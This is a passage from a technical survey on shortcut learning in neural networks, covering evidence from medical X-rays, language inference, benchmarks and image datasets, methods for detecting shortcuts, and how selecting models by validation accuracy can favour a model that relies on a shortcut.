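| Training data | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai only | 0.802 | 0.717 | – | 0.756 |
| NIH only | 0.695 | 0.750 | – | 0.725 |
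| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the network trained on both hospitals did about as well as the one trained on that hospital alone, and at Indiana it scored highest of the three networks. It looked far better only on the combined test, where identifying the hospital helps to rank the patients. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

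In a further experiment to isolate the effect of the hospital, Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well at Indiana as on its own test data. When one hospital had a rate of 9% and the other 1%, predicting from the hospital alone would give an AUROC of 0.71. The network's score on its own test data then rose significantly, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. Zech and colleagues caution that other differences between the hospitals may also have affected their results on the full data.

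Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, built stronger shortcuts into their training data. They first showed that a network can predict personal attributes from an X-ray, with an AUROC of 0.96 for sex and 0.91 for obesity. They then chose training patients so that one attribute matched the diagnosis of heart failure perfectly, and picked the learning rate on validation patients with the same skew. In the test patients, the attribute and the disease were unrelated.

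With sex as the planted attribute, the AUROC for heart failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 after training on similar data without the skew. The same kind of skew lowered the AUROC for pneumonia from 0.78 to 0.53 on one large public collection and from 0.82 to 0.63 on another. Skewing the data by age also significantly lowered the AUROC on both public collections, but the drop for heart failure was not significant. A skew towards patients with pacemakers did not measurably lower the AUROC, though few patients had pacemakers.

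The paper's abstract also gives AUROCs for heart failure of 0.66 and 0.84, from two ways of training on the same age-skewed patients. Ordinary training gave 0.66, and the network's heart failure scores predicted age (0.81) better than heart failure. The other method first trained the network to recognise pneumonia in data without the skew, then refitted only its last layer to the skewed heart failure data. This raised the AUROC for heart failure to 0.84 and lowered the one for age to 0.73. With only 111 test patients, the 95% confidence intervals for the two heart failure AUROCs are wide, 0.54 to 0.77 and 0.73 to 0.92.

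Selecting patients by age or sex also changes other things about the training data. Jabbour and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the patients stayed the same and the only cue was which of two strengths of blur they applied to each X-ray. A network could tell the two strengths apart with an AUROC of 0.98 in the easiest version, 0.85 in a middle one and 0.73 in the hardest. Training on X-rays whose blur matched the diagnosis perfectly significantly reduced performance in the easiest and middle versions but not in the hardest. Because the blur was equally predictive in all three versions, this fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on features that are easier to extract.

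Both studies used DenseNet-121, an image network from 2017, so their figures do not describe current medical systems. Li, Evtimov and colleagues note that the problem recurred in COVID-19 models, which lost accuracy when researchers removed cues such as hospital tags from the X-rays.

### Text

Much of the early evidence of shortcuts in text classifiers comes from *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the main datasets. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the workers' writing habits revealed the answers. For example, workers who had to write a contradiction often used a negative word such as "nobody".

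A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right on about 67% of SNLI, one of these datasets, and 53% of a more varied one called MultiNLI. Always guessing the most common label would be right on only about a third of either. This shows that the shortcut exists, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. Multimodal models can also answer many questions about a picture without seeing it.

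*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models use a different shortcut, the rule that a hypothesis follows from a premise if the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. The rule usually works on MultiNLI, but it fails on pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". Every pair in the paper's test set, HANS, has this overlap, and the hypothesis follows in half of them, so the rule scores 50%. BERT, one of the best language models of the time, was right on over 80% of MultiNLI but accepted most of the HANS hypotheses that do not follow.

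The weakness has persisted in classifiers trained this way. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, reports 59.0% on HANS after ordinary training on MultiNLI, nine points more than the overlap rule would get. Adding training examples rewritten in 12 different ways raised the score to 64.7%. Language models can also take shortcuts when they learn a task from examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) surveys the work on this.

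### Tables of numbers

Tanaka and colleagues ran an unusually clean test in their study of algorithm selection, because they could change the shortcut feature and be certain that the right answer stayed the same. An optimisation algorithm searches for the input that minimises a function. The best algorithm depends on the function, and models choose one using a table of features computed from the function's values at a sample of points.

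Their main experiment used two algorithms, BIPOP CMA-ES and Adaptive Nelder–Mead, that depend only on the order of values. Stretching or squeezing the values without changing their order therefore doesn't affect either algorithm, but it changes 23 of the 59 features in the table. A model that predicts which algorithm will win should make the same prediction before and after, so any loss of accuracy means it relied on information irrelevant to the task.

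Accuracy here is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. With all 59 features, the model's R² was 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. With only the 36 features that stretching does not change, it was 0.45 on both, so the model did better on the stretched problems without the other 23. When the values were stretched in four other random ways, the model with all 59 features had an R² between −0.04 and 0.13.

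Computing all the features from the ranks of the values, instead of the values themselves, gave 0.66 on both the original and the stretched problems. Of the three kinds of features compared, these were the best on the stretched problems, but someone choosing by the usual test score would have rejected them because they were the worst on the original ones.

The result covers only one pair of algorithms and one collection of 24 functions, and the comparison with the 36 features became inconclusive when Tanaka and colleagues accounted for the choice of functions. None of their models did better than predicting the average on functions missing from the training data, so removing this shortcut did not produce a model that works on new problems in general.

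### Several shortcuts at once

Most benchmarks contain one known shortcut, but real data can contain many. Suppressing one can increase the errors caused by another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues compared this to the game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

They demonstrated it with UrbanCars, an artificial dataset in the style of Waterbirds. Each picture shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time (an alley for a sedan, a forest road for a truck), and so does the object (a fire hydrant or a cow). The two cues are independent within each type of car, so neither matches the car in only 0.25% of the pictures.

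They then tried methods that use labels for the shortcuts. One was *group DRO*, from the Waterbirds paper of Sagawa and colleagues, which gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss. The table gives its accuracy by which cues mislead, calculated from the gaps that Li, Evtimov and colleagues report:

| Training | Same mix as training data | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
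|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

With labels for one cue, the network handled that cue better and the other one worse. Three other methods showed the same pattern. With labels for both cues, group DRO no longer made either problem much worse, but its score fell six points on data like the training data.

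Methods that work without shortcut labels had a related problem. Several of them use an ordinary network's early mistakes to infer which examples conflict with the shortcut. After one pass over UrbanCars, the network's predictions matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. One such method, Just Train Twice, increased errors from the object when it used the mistakes from the first pass, and errors from the background when it used those from the second. Which shortcut it corrected therefore depended on when the first round of training stopped.

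A natural explanation is that a network deprived of one shortcut relies more on the other. Alavi shows that the pattern can arise even if its reliance on the other shortcut stays the same. In this simplified model, the core feature and the shortcuts each vote for a label, and they are independent of one another once the label is known. With unlimited data, ordinary training gives each feature a vote of size

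s = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ))

where ρ is how often the feature points to the right label. Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time, which gives it a vote of 2.20, and the background and the object are each right 95% of the time, which gives them 2.94. Suppressing the object sets its vote to zero and leaves the others unchanged. For pictures in which the core feature points the right way, the votes for the right label minus those against it are then:

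| Cues that mislead | Neither suppressed | Object suppressed | Both suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Background | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Object | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Both | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

A negative total means a wrong answer. At first, the network classifies pictures with a misleading background correctly only because the object cancels the background's contribution to the total. Without the object, the background's contribution outweighs the core feature's, although the background contributes no more than before.

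Alavi proved that in this model, suppressing another shortcut always raises the lowest total, so worst-group accuracy cannot fall. The UrbanCars results are consistent with this. In all eight cases where a method had labels for only one cue, accuracy on pictures where both cues mislead was between 31% and 70%, higher than after ordinary training. A benchmark that reports only worst-group accuracy would therefore show an improvement but not the groups that got worse.

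Alavi also tested the theory on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Varying the backgrounds in training lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. The losses were much larger in a task with small pictures of cats and dogs and four planted shortcuts. When a suppressed cue had favored the correct answer and another cue still favored the wrong one, accuracy dropped by 32.7 points on average. The theory also predicted that further changes would not affect groups in which every misleading cue was already suppressed, but accuracy in those groups fell by 8.5 points, because the network often misjudged the animal itself and the remaining shortcuts had been correcting those errors.

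Li, Evtimov and colleagues addressed this problem by training a separate last layer for each known shortcut and combining their outputs. On UrbanCars, this reduced the drop in accuracy when both cues are misleading, from 69 points to 6. The method requires knowing the kinds of shortcut in advance. Steinmann and colleagues point out that the usual evaluations have the same limit, since they check whether a model avoids known shortcuts but not whether it now relies on unknown ones. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method that aims to weaken, rather than eliminate, the influence of several shortcuts in transformers, and leaves open how shortcuts interact.

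### Planted and naturally occurring shortcuts

These studies differ in whether the researchers created the link between the shortcut and the label, and in how they changed the data to expose it:

| Shortcut | Link to the label in training | Change that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark on cartons | Already in ImageNet | Watermark added to every picture |
| Frequency patterns | Already in ImageNet | Other frequencies removed; drawings and toys |
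| White trucks | Strengthened by the researchers | Test data without the added bias |
| Hospital | Already in the data; also planted | X-rays from a third source |
| Age, sex or blur in X-rays | Planted | Test patients without the link |
| Wording of the hypothesis | Already in SNLI and MultiNLI | Premise removed |
| Word overlap | Already in MultiNLI | New sentence pairs |
| Spacing of function values | Already in the benchmark | Values stretched, order kept |
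| Background and object in UrbanCars | Planted | Test pictures without the link |

In nearly all of these cases, ordinary test data contained the same link as the training data, so using the shortcut raised test accuracy. The carton watermark is an exception, because it is missing from ImageNet's validation pictures. The networks' low accuracy on that class was a clue to the shortcut, but one class in a thousand hardly affects average accuracy.

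The planted shortcuts give the clearest evidence that networks will use such a cue, since the researchers controlled how well it predicted the label. They are a poor guide to the size of the problem elsewhere, because most of the planted cues predicted the label correctly 90% to 100% of the time, and real ones may be weaker. Where the shortcut already existed in the data, the size of the drop in performance is realistic, but its cause is often less certain because a new hospital or a collection of cartoons differs from the training data in many ways. The tests with the carton watermark and the stretched function values avoid both problems, since the researchers found the shortcut in existing data and then changed little besides the cue.

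## How shortcuts are detected

Data from a new source are not always available and often don't show why a model fails, so researchers have developed more targeted tests. These tests remove part of the input, change a single feature, examine the network's internals or use information from training.

These tests provide evidence either that a shortcut is *available*, meaning that some feature of the data predicts the label without the core feature, or that a model *uses* it, meaning that the model's predictions depend on that feature. Someone building a benchmark needs to know which shortcuts are available, while someone deciding whether to trust a model needs to know which ones it uses.

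### Removing the input that the task needs

The simplest test is to remove the part of the input that contains the core feature. If a model still does better than chance, the rest of the input must contain information about the answer. Gururangan and colleagues did this with sentence pairs by hiding the premise. Researchers now often do it with questions about images by leaving out the image.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians judged to require the picture. The text often contains little more than a request for the diagnosis. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 66.28% with the pictures and 37.71% without them, so it kept 38% of its margin over chance when the pictures were removed.

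To find out how GPT-5 could answer questions without their pictures, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from other questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20% without the pictures but rose to 90.9% with them. The original wrong options had therefore helped it answer without the pictures. The questions may have been in its training data, allowing it to recognise the set of options, or the right answer may have stood out among related diagnoses. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

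GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% without the images because it often refused to answer. Refusing is arguably the right response to a missing image, but it means the score doesn't measure how much GPT-4o relies on the wording when it has the image.

The prompt can also change the result. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without their images. They either left out the image without comment or told the model it was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when they asked for a guess. Benchmark designers often use prompts that ask for a guess to find questions that don't need the image, so they probably miss some of those questions.

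Four leading models from 2025 kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy across six benchmarks when the images were removed and the prompt didn't mention that they were missing. These percentages include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, keeping 71% of its score. If the 20% expected from guessing is subtracted from both scores, it kept 57%.

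A model can get a high blind score without doing anything wrong. On questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal, Gu and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 86.59% with pictures and 82.91% without. The questions include a short description of the patient, which doctors would use too. The result shows that the questions are a poor test of reading images, but it doesn't show that the model reasons badly about the text.

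Withholding different parts of a question helps to locate the information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, did this with 7,706 questions from six medical datasets, averaging over 13 configurations of open models. They also built a filtered set of 1,000 questions that are harder to answer without the image:

| Input | All questions | Filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% | 26.59% |
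| Question and options | 53.96% | 5.21% |
| Image and options | 43.84% | 28.47% |
| Options only | 29.71% | 12.33% |

Chance is about 22% for the full collection, so even the options alone contain some information about the answer. The 5.21% in the filtered set is harder to interpret, because guessing would give 20% or more. A model with no useful information should score at chance, so the filtering seems to have removed questions that models got right by luck and left many in which the text points to a wrong answer.

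Asadi and colleagues proposed a filter with the same problem. It removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions, so the filter would remove about half of a benchmark even if it had no shortcuts. With real models, it removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below chance. The remaining questions can help compare the models used to filter them, as Asadi and colleagues intend, but the scores underestimate how well those models read images. In their comparison, the same model came first before and after filtering on all three benchmarks, while the other two changed places on two of them.

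### Training a blind model on the test set

An ordinary blind test measures what a model can already answer without the image. It doesn't measure what a model could learn from regularities in the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose training a text-only model on the benchmark itself. They divide the test questions into five parts, train the language model Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four parts, and score it on the fifth. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that did not train on it. The gain over the same model's score before this training shows how far the answers follow patterns in the text:

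| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain (from unrounded scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which showed the largest gains, use questions built from templates. VSI-Bench questions are about rooms shown in videos, and "2" is the right answer to over half of the counting questions. Among the CV-Bench questions about which object is closer, 64 include books, and books are the right answer to 60 of them.

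MMMU consists of college-level questions on many subjects. The blind model learned little from the text of these questions, yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice ones without the images, so it must be using mostly knowledge from its earlier training. The two kinds of shortcut need different remedies, since changing the distribution of answers would help with VSI-Bench but not with MMMU.

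The method audits a benchmark rather than a model, but a separate experiment shows how a model could benefit from the patterns. Brown, Yang and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them, so nearly all of the improvement was available without the videos. This doesn't prove that the model ignored the videos when it had them, because it could have used them to reach some of the same answers.

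### Changing only the suspected feature

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a shortcut is to change the shortcut feature and keep everything else the same. This is a *counterfactual test*. If f(c, s) is the model's prediction for an input with core feature c and shortcut feature s, the test compares

f(c, s) with f(c, s′)

where s′ is a different value of the shortcut feature. If the predictions differ, the model uses the feature. The experiments with the carton watermark and the stretched function values were of this kind, and so were Pfungst's tests of Clever Hans. For language models, renaming the objects in a puzzle can expose an answer that only lists those objects instead of stating a general rule.

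Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn the comparison into a score. They take inputs that lack the shortcut feature and that the model does not assign to class j, the class that the feature indicates. They then add the feature and count how often the prediction changes to j:

score = P( f(x with the feature) = j, given f(x) ≠ j )

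A score near 1 means that adding the feature is almost always enough to produce the label. A low score is weaker evidence that a model is free of shortcuts, because the test covers only the features that somebody thought to add.

Changing only one feature of a question can be difficult. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspected that models favour long answers, so they collected 306 questions in which the right option was the longest. A language model lengthened one or two wrong options in each question and left the right one unchanged. Average accuracy over 17 model configurations fell by 6.58 points. Two other sets of 101 questions tested different cues. Rewriting wrong options that stood out through words such as "always" or "only" lowered accuracy by 3.50 points, and removing distinctive wording about location or direction lowered it by 4.77 points.

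The additional errors behind these drops went to the lengthened options, which the models chose 9.47 points more often. They chose the unchanged wrong options 2.87 points less often. If the rewritten questions had only been harder, the errors should have spread over all the wrong options. The models' choices fit a preference for long answers, although the rewriting may also have made the lengthened options more convincing. The effect varied a lot between models. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, lost 10.7 points, while GPT-5.4 lost 1.8, which could be due to chance.

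A counterfactual test can also show that a model doesn't depend on a suspicious feature. Wang, Zhang and colleagues took 200 medical images and removed the arrows, circles and similar marks that pointed to the relevant part of each. Explanations from two configurations of MedGemma, a medical model, mentioned or relied on the marks in 41% of cases, but the configurations' average accuracy did not fall when the marks were removed. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell by 3.55 points. A model's explanation is therefore a poor guide to how much its answer depends on a given cue.

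One can also detect shortcuts by changing the core feature and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Gu and colleagues replaced the picture in each of 40 medical questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. This suggests that models sometimes keep giving an answer associated with the text, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new pictures may also have been harder to read. Counting how often a model repeats its original answer would help distinguish between these explanations.

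### When the feature is hard to edit

It is hard to edit an X-ray so that only the patient's age changes. Age is also a legitimate clue to many diseases, so a model that uses it isn't necessarily making a mistake. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore vary how much information about age a model contains. Here, a model is fair if its error rates are the same for patients of all ages. They count age as a shortcut if its influence makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

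Their network has a shared part, which turns an X-ray into a list of features, and an output that predicts a disease from those features. They add a second output that predicts age. Training the shared part to help the age output adds information about age to the features, and training it to hinder that output removes some. They train 125 networks, five at each of 25 settings for how strongly the shared part helps or hinders the age output.

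One way to detect a shortcut based on age is to freeze the features of several networks and measure a simple linear model's error when it predicts patients' ages from each network's features. The next step is to calculate the correlation between this error and the networks' unfairness. A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age tend to be fairer, which indicates a shortcut.

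They applied the test to effusion (fluid around the lungs) using the original X-rays, a selection that strengthened the link with age, and one that removed it. They also tested a network that recognises acne and other skin conditions:

| Task and training data | Difference in average age, with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
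| Effusion, stronger link with age | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, link removed | about zero | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The three effusion results follow the expected pattern. In the acne network's training data, acne was strongly linked to age. The network also contained a lot of information about age and was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but the correlation (−0.177) was not significant. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues conclude that the unfairness probably has another main cause, such as acne looking different in older people. However, the correlation is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-rays, so the evidence against an age shortcut is weak.

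A more common method is to stop after training the linear model, which researchers call a *probe*. Probes can often recover sensitive attributes from a network's features, according to *ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 paper on tools for detecting shortcuts in medical images. But a network can contain information without using it. Among effusion networks whose features predicted age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on the strongly linked data were 24 times as unfair as those trained on the balanced data, even though a probe would have given both the same result.

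The full test needs every patient's age and many trained networks. It shows whether a shortcut is present, but not how much harm the shortcut does.

### Attribution maps

An *attribution map* marks the parts of an input that seem to matter most for a prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a slight change to any one pixel would change the output. If the map for an X-ray highlights a hospital tag, the natural conclusion is that the network uses the tag. Adebayo and colleagues mention a well-known 2016 case in which an explanation method showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

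Gradient maps are unstable, however. As Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla explain in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), an imperceptible change to an input can alter the map drastically while the prediction stays the same. A function of one number shows how this can happen:

f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

Saliency maps based on gradients can mislead because a function's slope at one point may not show how the function behaves nearby. For example, the function x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope is 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), which varies between −9 and 11. Moving x by about 0.003 is enough to go from one extreme to the other. Deep networks are also highly nonlinear, so a saliency map may describe how the network treats one exact image but not similar ones.

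Kang, Anzaku and colleagues note in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2026) that some methods produce plausible maps even for networks with random, untrained weights. Such maps may reflect the edges and shapes in the picture more than what the network has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution maps on networks whose behaviour they already knew. They planted a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They used their counterfactual score to confirm which networks used the planted feature. They then measured how similar each map was to an ideal one that marked only that feature, from close to 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones.

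For hand X-rays with a tag, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, for networks that used the tag, but still between 0.46 and 0.61 for networks that did not. For the dog photographs, plain gradient maps were closer to the ideal for networks that ignored the tag (0.76) than for networks that used it (0.71). None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background. The maps also failed to expose a shortcut when the researchers looked only at pictures without the planted feature, as someone who doesn't know what to look for would likely do.

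In one study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. Among people not warned about possible shortcuts, those who saw explanations gave the classifier that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. The explanations seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model.

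Among participants who received a warning, only the group that saw results from TCAV rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies, such as stripes, so it is more suited to testing for a suspected shortcut than to finding an unknown one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, contrary to the general conclusion. Part of the disagreement is over how to evaluate explanations, since researchers have no agreed method.

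Kang and colleagues propose an alternative for vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches. Their model divides a picture into 196 patches. They remove one patch at a time and record the drop in the model's confidence in the right class. They then compare patches inside a box around the object with patches outside it:

ratio = average drop outside the box / average drop inside the box

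A ratio above 1 suggests that the model relies more on the surroundings than on the object. The ratio measures the effect of changing the input, rather than a slope at one point. A transformer can process a picture with a patch missing, so the researchers can remove the patch instead of covering it with grey, which could itself affect the prediction.

The method needs a box around the object in every picture, and it can't detect a shortcut inside the box, such as the colour of a truck. It may also underestimate how much the model relies on a large background. If water fills a hundred patches, removing one leaves plenty for the model to use.

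### Where in the network a shortcut forms

If one layer were responsible for a shortcut, researchers could look for it there and perhaps repair only that layer. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether shortcuts are localized in this way. They prepared two versions of each dataset, a clean one in which the shortcut feature did not predict the label and a skewed one in which it nearly always did. They divided several image networks into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on the clean data and others on the skewed data.

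On clean test pictures from Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 had an error rate of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. The researchers attributed such increases to particular blocks with two measures:

encoding = error(all blocks skewed) − error(chosen blocks clean, others skewed)

forgetting = error(chosen blocks skewed, others clean) − error(all blocks clean)

Encoding measures how much the chosen blocks increase later layers' reliance on the shortcut. Forgetting measures how much useful information about the core feature is lost when those blocks learn from skewed data.

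No single block explained the whole increase. The most detailed results are for small photographs with a handwritten digit in the corner as the shortcut. In a ResNet-18, one block contributed at most 66% for encoding and 5% for forgetting. The six encoding contributions add up to 144%, so the blocks' effects overlap and cannot be studied separately.

Measuring groups of blocks from the input onwards showed more clearly that earlier blocks did most of the encoding and the last ones most of the forgetting. For the ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, training only the last layer on clean data and the earlier layers on skewed data produced just a third of the total increase in error. The earlier layers had therefore kept much of the information about the birds, which the last layer of an ordinary network does not fully use.

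Which layers encoded a shortcut depended on the dataset and the type of network, so there is no particular layer to inspect in a new model. Networks encoded the corner digit in relatively early blocks, but gender in CelebA mostly in a late one. The method also requires a clean version of the data, so it is useful for studying a known shortcut but not for finding an unknown one.

### Using the training record

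The order in which a network learns its examples can also reveal a shortcut. The two-weight model described earlier classified aligned examples correctly after one step of training, but conflicting ones only after 23. Methods such as Just Train Twice therefore treat a network's early mistakes as likely conflicting examples. Another method, SPARE, groups examples by the network's outputs after one or two passes over the data.

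These methods don't require anyone to name the shortcut, but they depend on stopping training at the right time, as the UrbanCars results showed. If training stops too early, the network also misclassifies many aligned examples, and if training stops too late, the network has already learned the conflicting ones. Unusual or wrongly labelled examples can also be slow to learn, even if no shortcut is involved.

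According to Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, researchers usually choose the stopping time using a validation set with group labels, even though these methods are meant to work without them. Kumar instead uses a fully trained network. Such a network classifies nearly all training examples correctly, so its mistakes no longer separate the groups. But it may have memorised the conflicting examples individually, which would make its predictions on them easier to disturb.

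The test is simple. Kumar blurs every Waterbirds training picture enough to remove fine detail, and flags a picture if the blur changes its predicted class:

| Group | Pictures | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test found 70.4% of the conflicting pictures. It also flagged many others, and only 36.6% of the 462 flagged pictures were really conflicting.

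Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged pictures and retrained the network, drawing equally often from the four resulting sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Retraining with the true groups instead gave 85.8%. The false alarms did little harm because they only made the network train on some ordinary pictures more often.

Among pictures whose background conflicted with the bird, accuracy rose by 23.5 points for waterbirds on land but only 3.2 points for landbirds on water. A difference in false alarms may partly explain this gap. Based on the flag rates, conflicting pictures rose from 5% to about 26% of the waterbirds seen in training, but only from 5% to about 18% of the landbirds.

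The flags may have an explanation other than memorisation. Strong blur removes the details of a bird but keeps the colours of the background. In a blurred image of a gull in a forest, most of the remaining evidence is the forest, and this alone may switch the network's prediction to landbird. If so, the method works on Waterbirds partly because the blur preserves the shortcut. It could fail when the shortcut is a small watermark or a fine texture, which the blur would destroy. Repeating the test with a change that preserves fine detail would help to decide between the explanations.

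The result also comes from one dataset and a single run, without a direct comparison to other methods. The starting point of 57.3% is low. Ordinary training reached 60% to 75% in the other Waterbirds studies, so the improvement might be smaller over a better-trained network. If the method works elsewhere, the flagged examples could also help choose between models.

### Finding an unsuspected shortcut

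The methods differ most in how much someone has to know before using them:

| Method | Knowledge needed beforehand | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the core input | Which part of the input the task needs | A shortcut is available |
| Training a blind model on the test set | Which part of the input the task needs | Models could learn a shortcut from the benchmark |
| Counterfactual test | The shortcut feature and a way to change it | The model uses the feature |
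| Varying what the network encodes | The shortcut feature, with a label for every example | The feature makes the model less fair |
| Attribution map | Formally nothing, but in practice what to look for | The model may use the marked area |
| Removing patches | Where the object is | The model uses something outside the object |
| Training blocks separately | The shortcut feature and data without it | Which layers contribute |
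| Early mistakes or blur | No named shortcut, but suitable settings | The flagged examples may conflict with a shortcut |

Methods that can start without a named shortcut generally give the least specific results. They may flag a set of pictures, but a person still has to look through them and form a hypothesis about what they have in common. Comparing the errors of many models is another way to find such groups of pictures. Once someone suspects a feature, a counterfactual test can establish whether the model uses it, if it's possible to change that feature without altering the core feature.

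## How selecting for validation accuracy favours shortcuts

Practitioners usually choose a model by its validation accuracy, without running any of these tests. If the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, this can lead them to reject a better model in favour of one that relies more on the shortcut.

### How a worse model can score higher

If π is the share of aligned examples in the validation set, the formula for average accuracy becomes

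average accuracy = π · Acc(aligned) + (1 − π) · Acc(conflicting)

Suppose that 95% of the examples are aligned, as in the Waterbirds training set, and that there are two candidates. Model A relies heavily on the shortcut, and classifies 99% of aligned examples correctly but only 40% of conflicting ones. Model B relies on it less, and gets 95% and 85% right. Their scores are

A: 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 40% = 96.05%

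B: 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 85% = 94.50%

A developer who selects the model with the higher validation accuracy picks A, which is wrong on most conflicting examples. On a balanced validation set, with as many conflicting examples as aligned ones, A would score 69.5% and B would score 90%.

The two models tie when B's loss of 4 points on aligned examples exactly offsets its gain of 45 points on conflicting ones:

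4π = 45(1 − π), so π = 45/49, or about 91.8%

| Share of aligned examples | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.5% | 90.0% | B |
| 80% | 87.2% | 93.0% | B |
| 90% | 93.1% | 94.0% | B |
| 95% | 96.05% | 94.5% | A |
| 99% | 98.4% | 94.9% | A |

More generally, if a shortcut raises accuracy by g points on aligned examples and lowers it by h points on conflicting ones, it raises average accuracy whenever π, the share of aligned examples, is greater than h/(g + h). When 95% of examples are aligned, a gain of one point on them offsets a loss of 19 points on the rest.

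Selecting for validation accuracy favours a shortcut only if the shortcut helps on aligned examples. The background helps on Waterbirds because real networks misidentify some birds, and the background usually indicates the correct label for those. A network that ignored the background and identified 94% of the birds in every group would score lower than a rule that uses only the background, which scores 95%.

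Trained models show the same trade-off. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, compared five training methods on four datasets. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy for three of the methods:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 93.3% / 86.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 88.0% / 81.1% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
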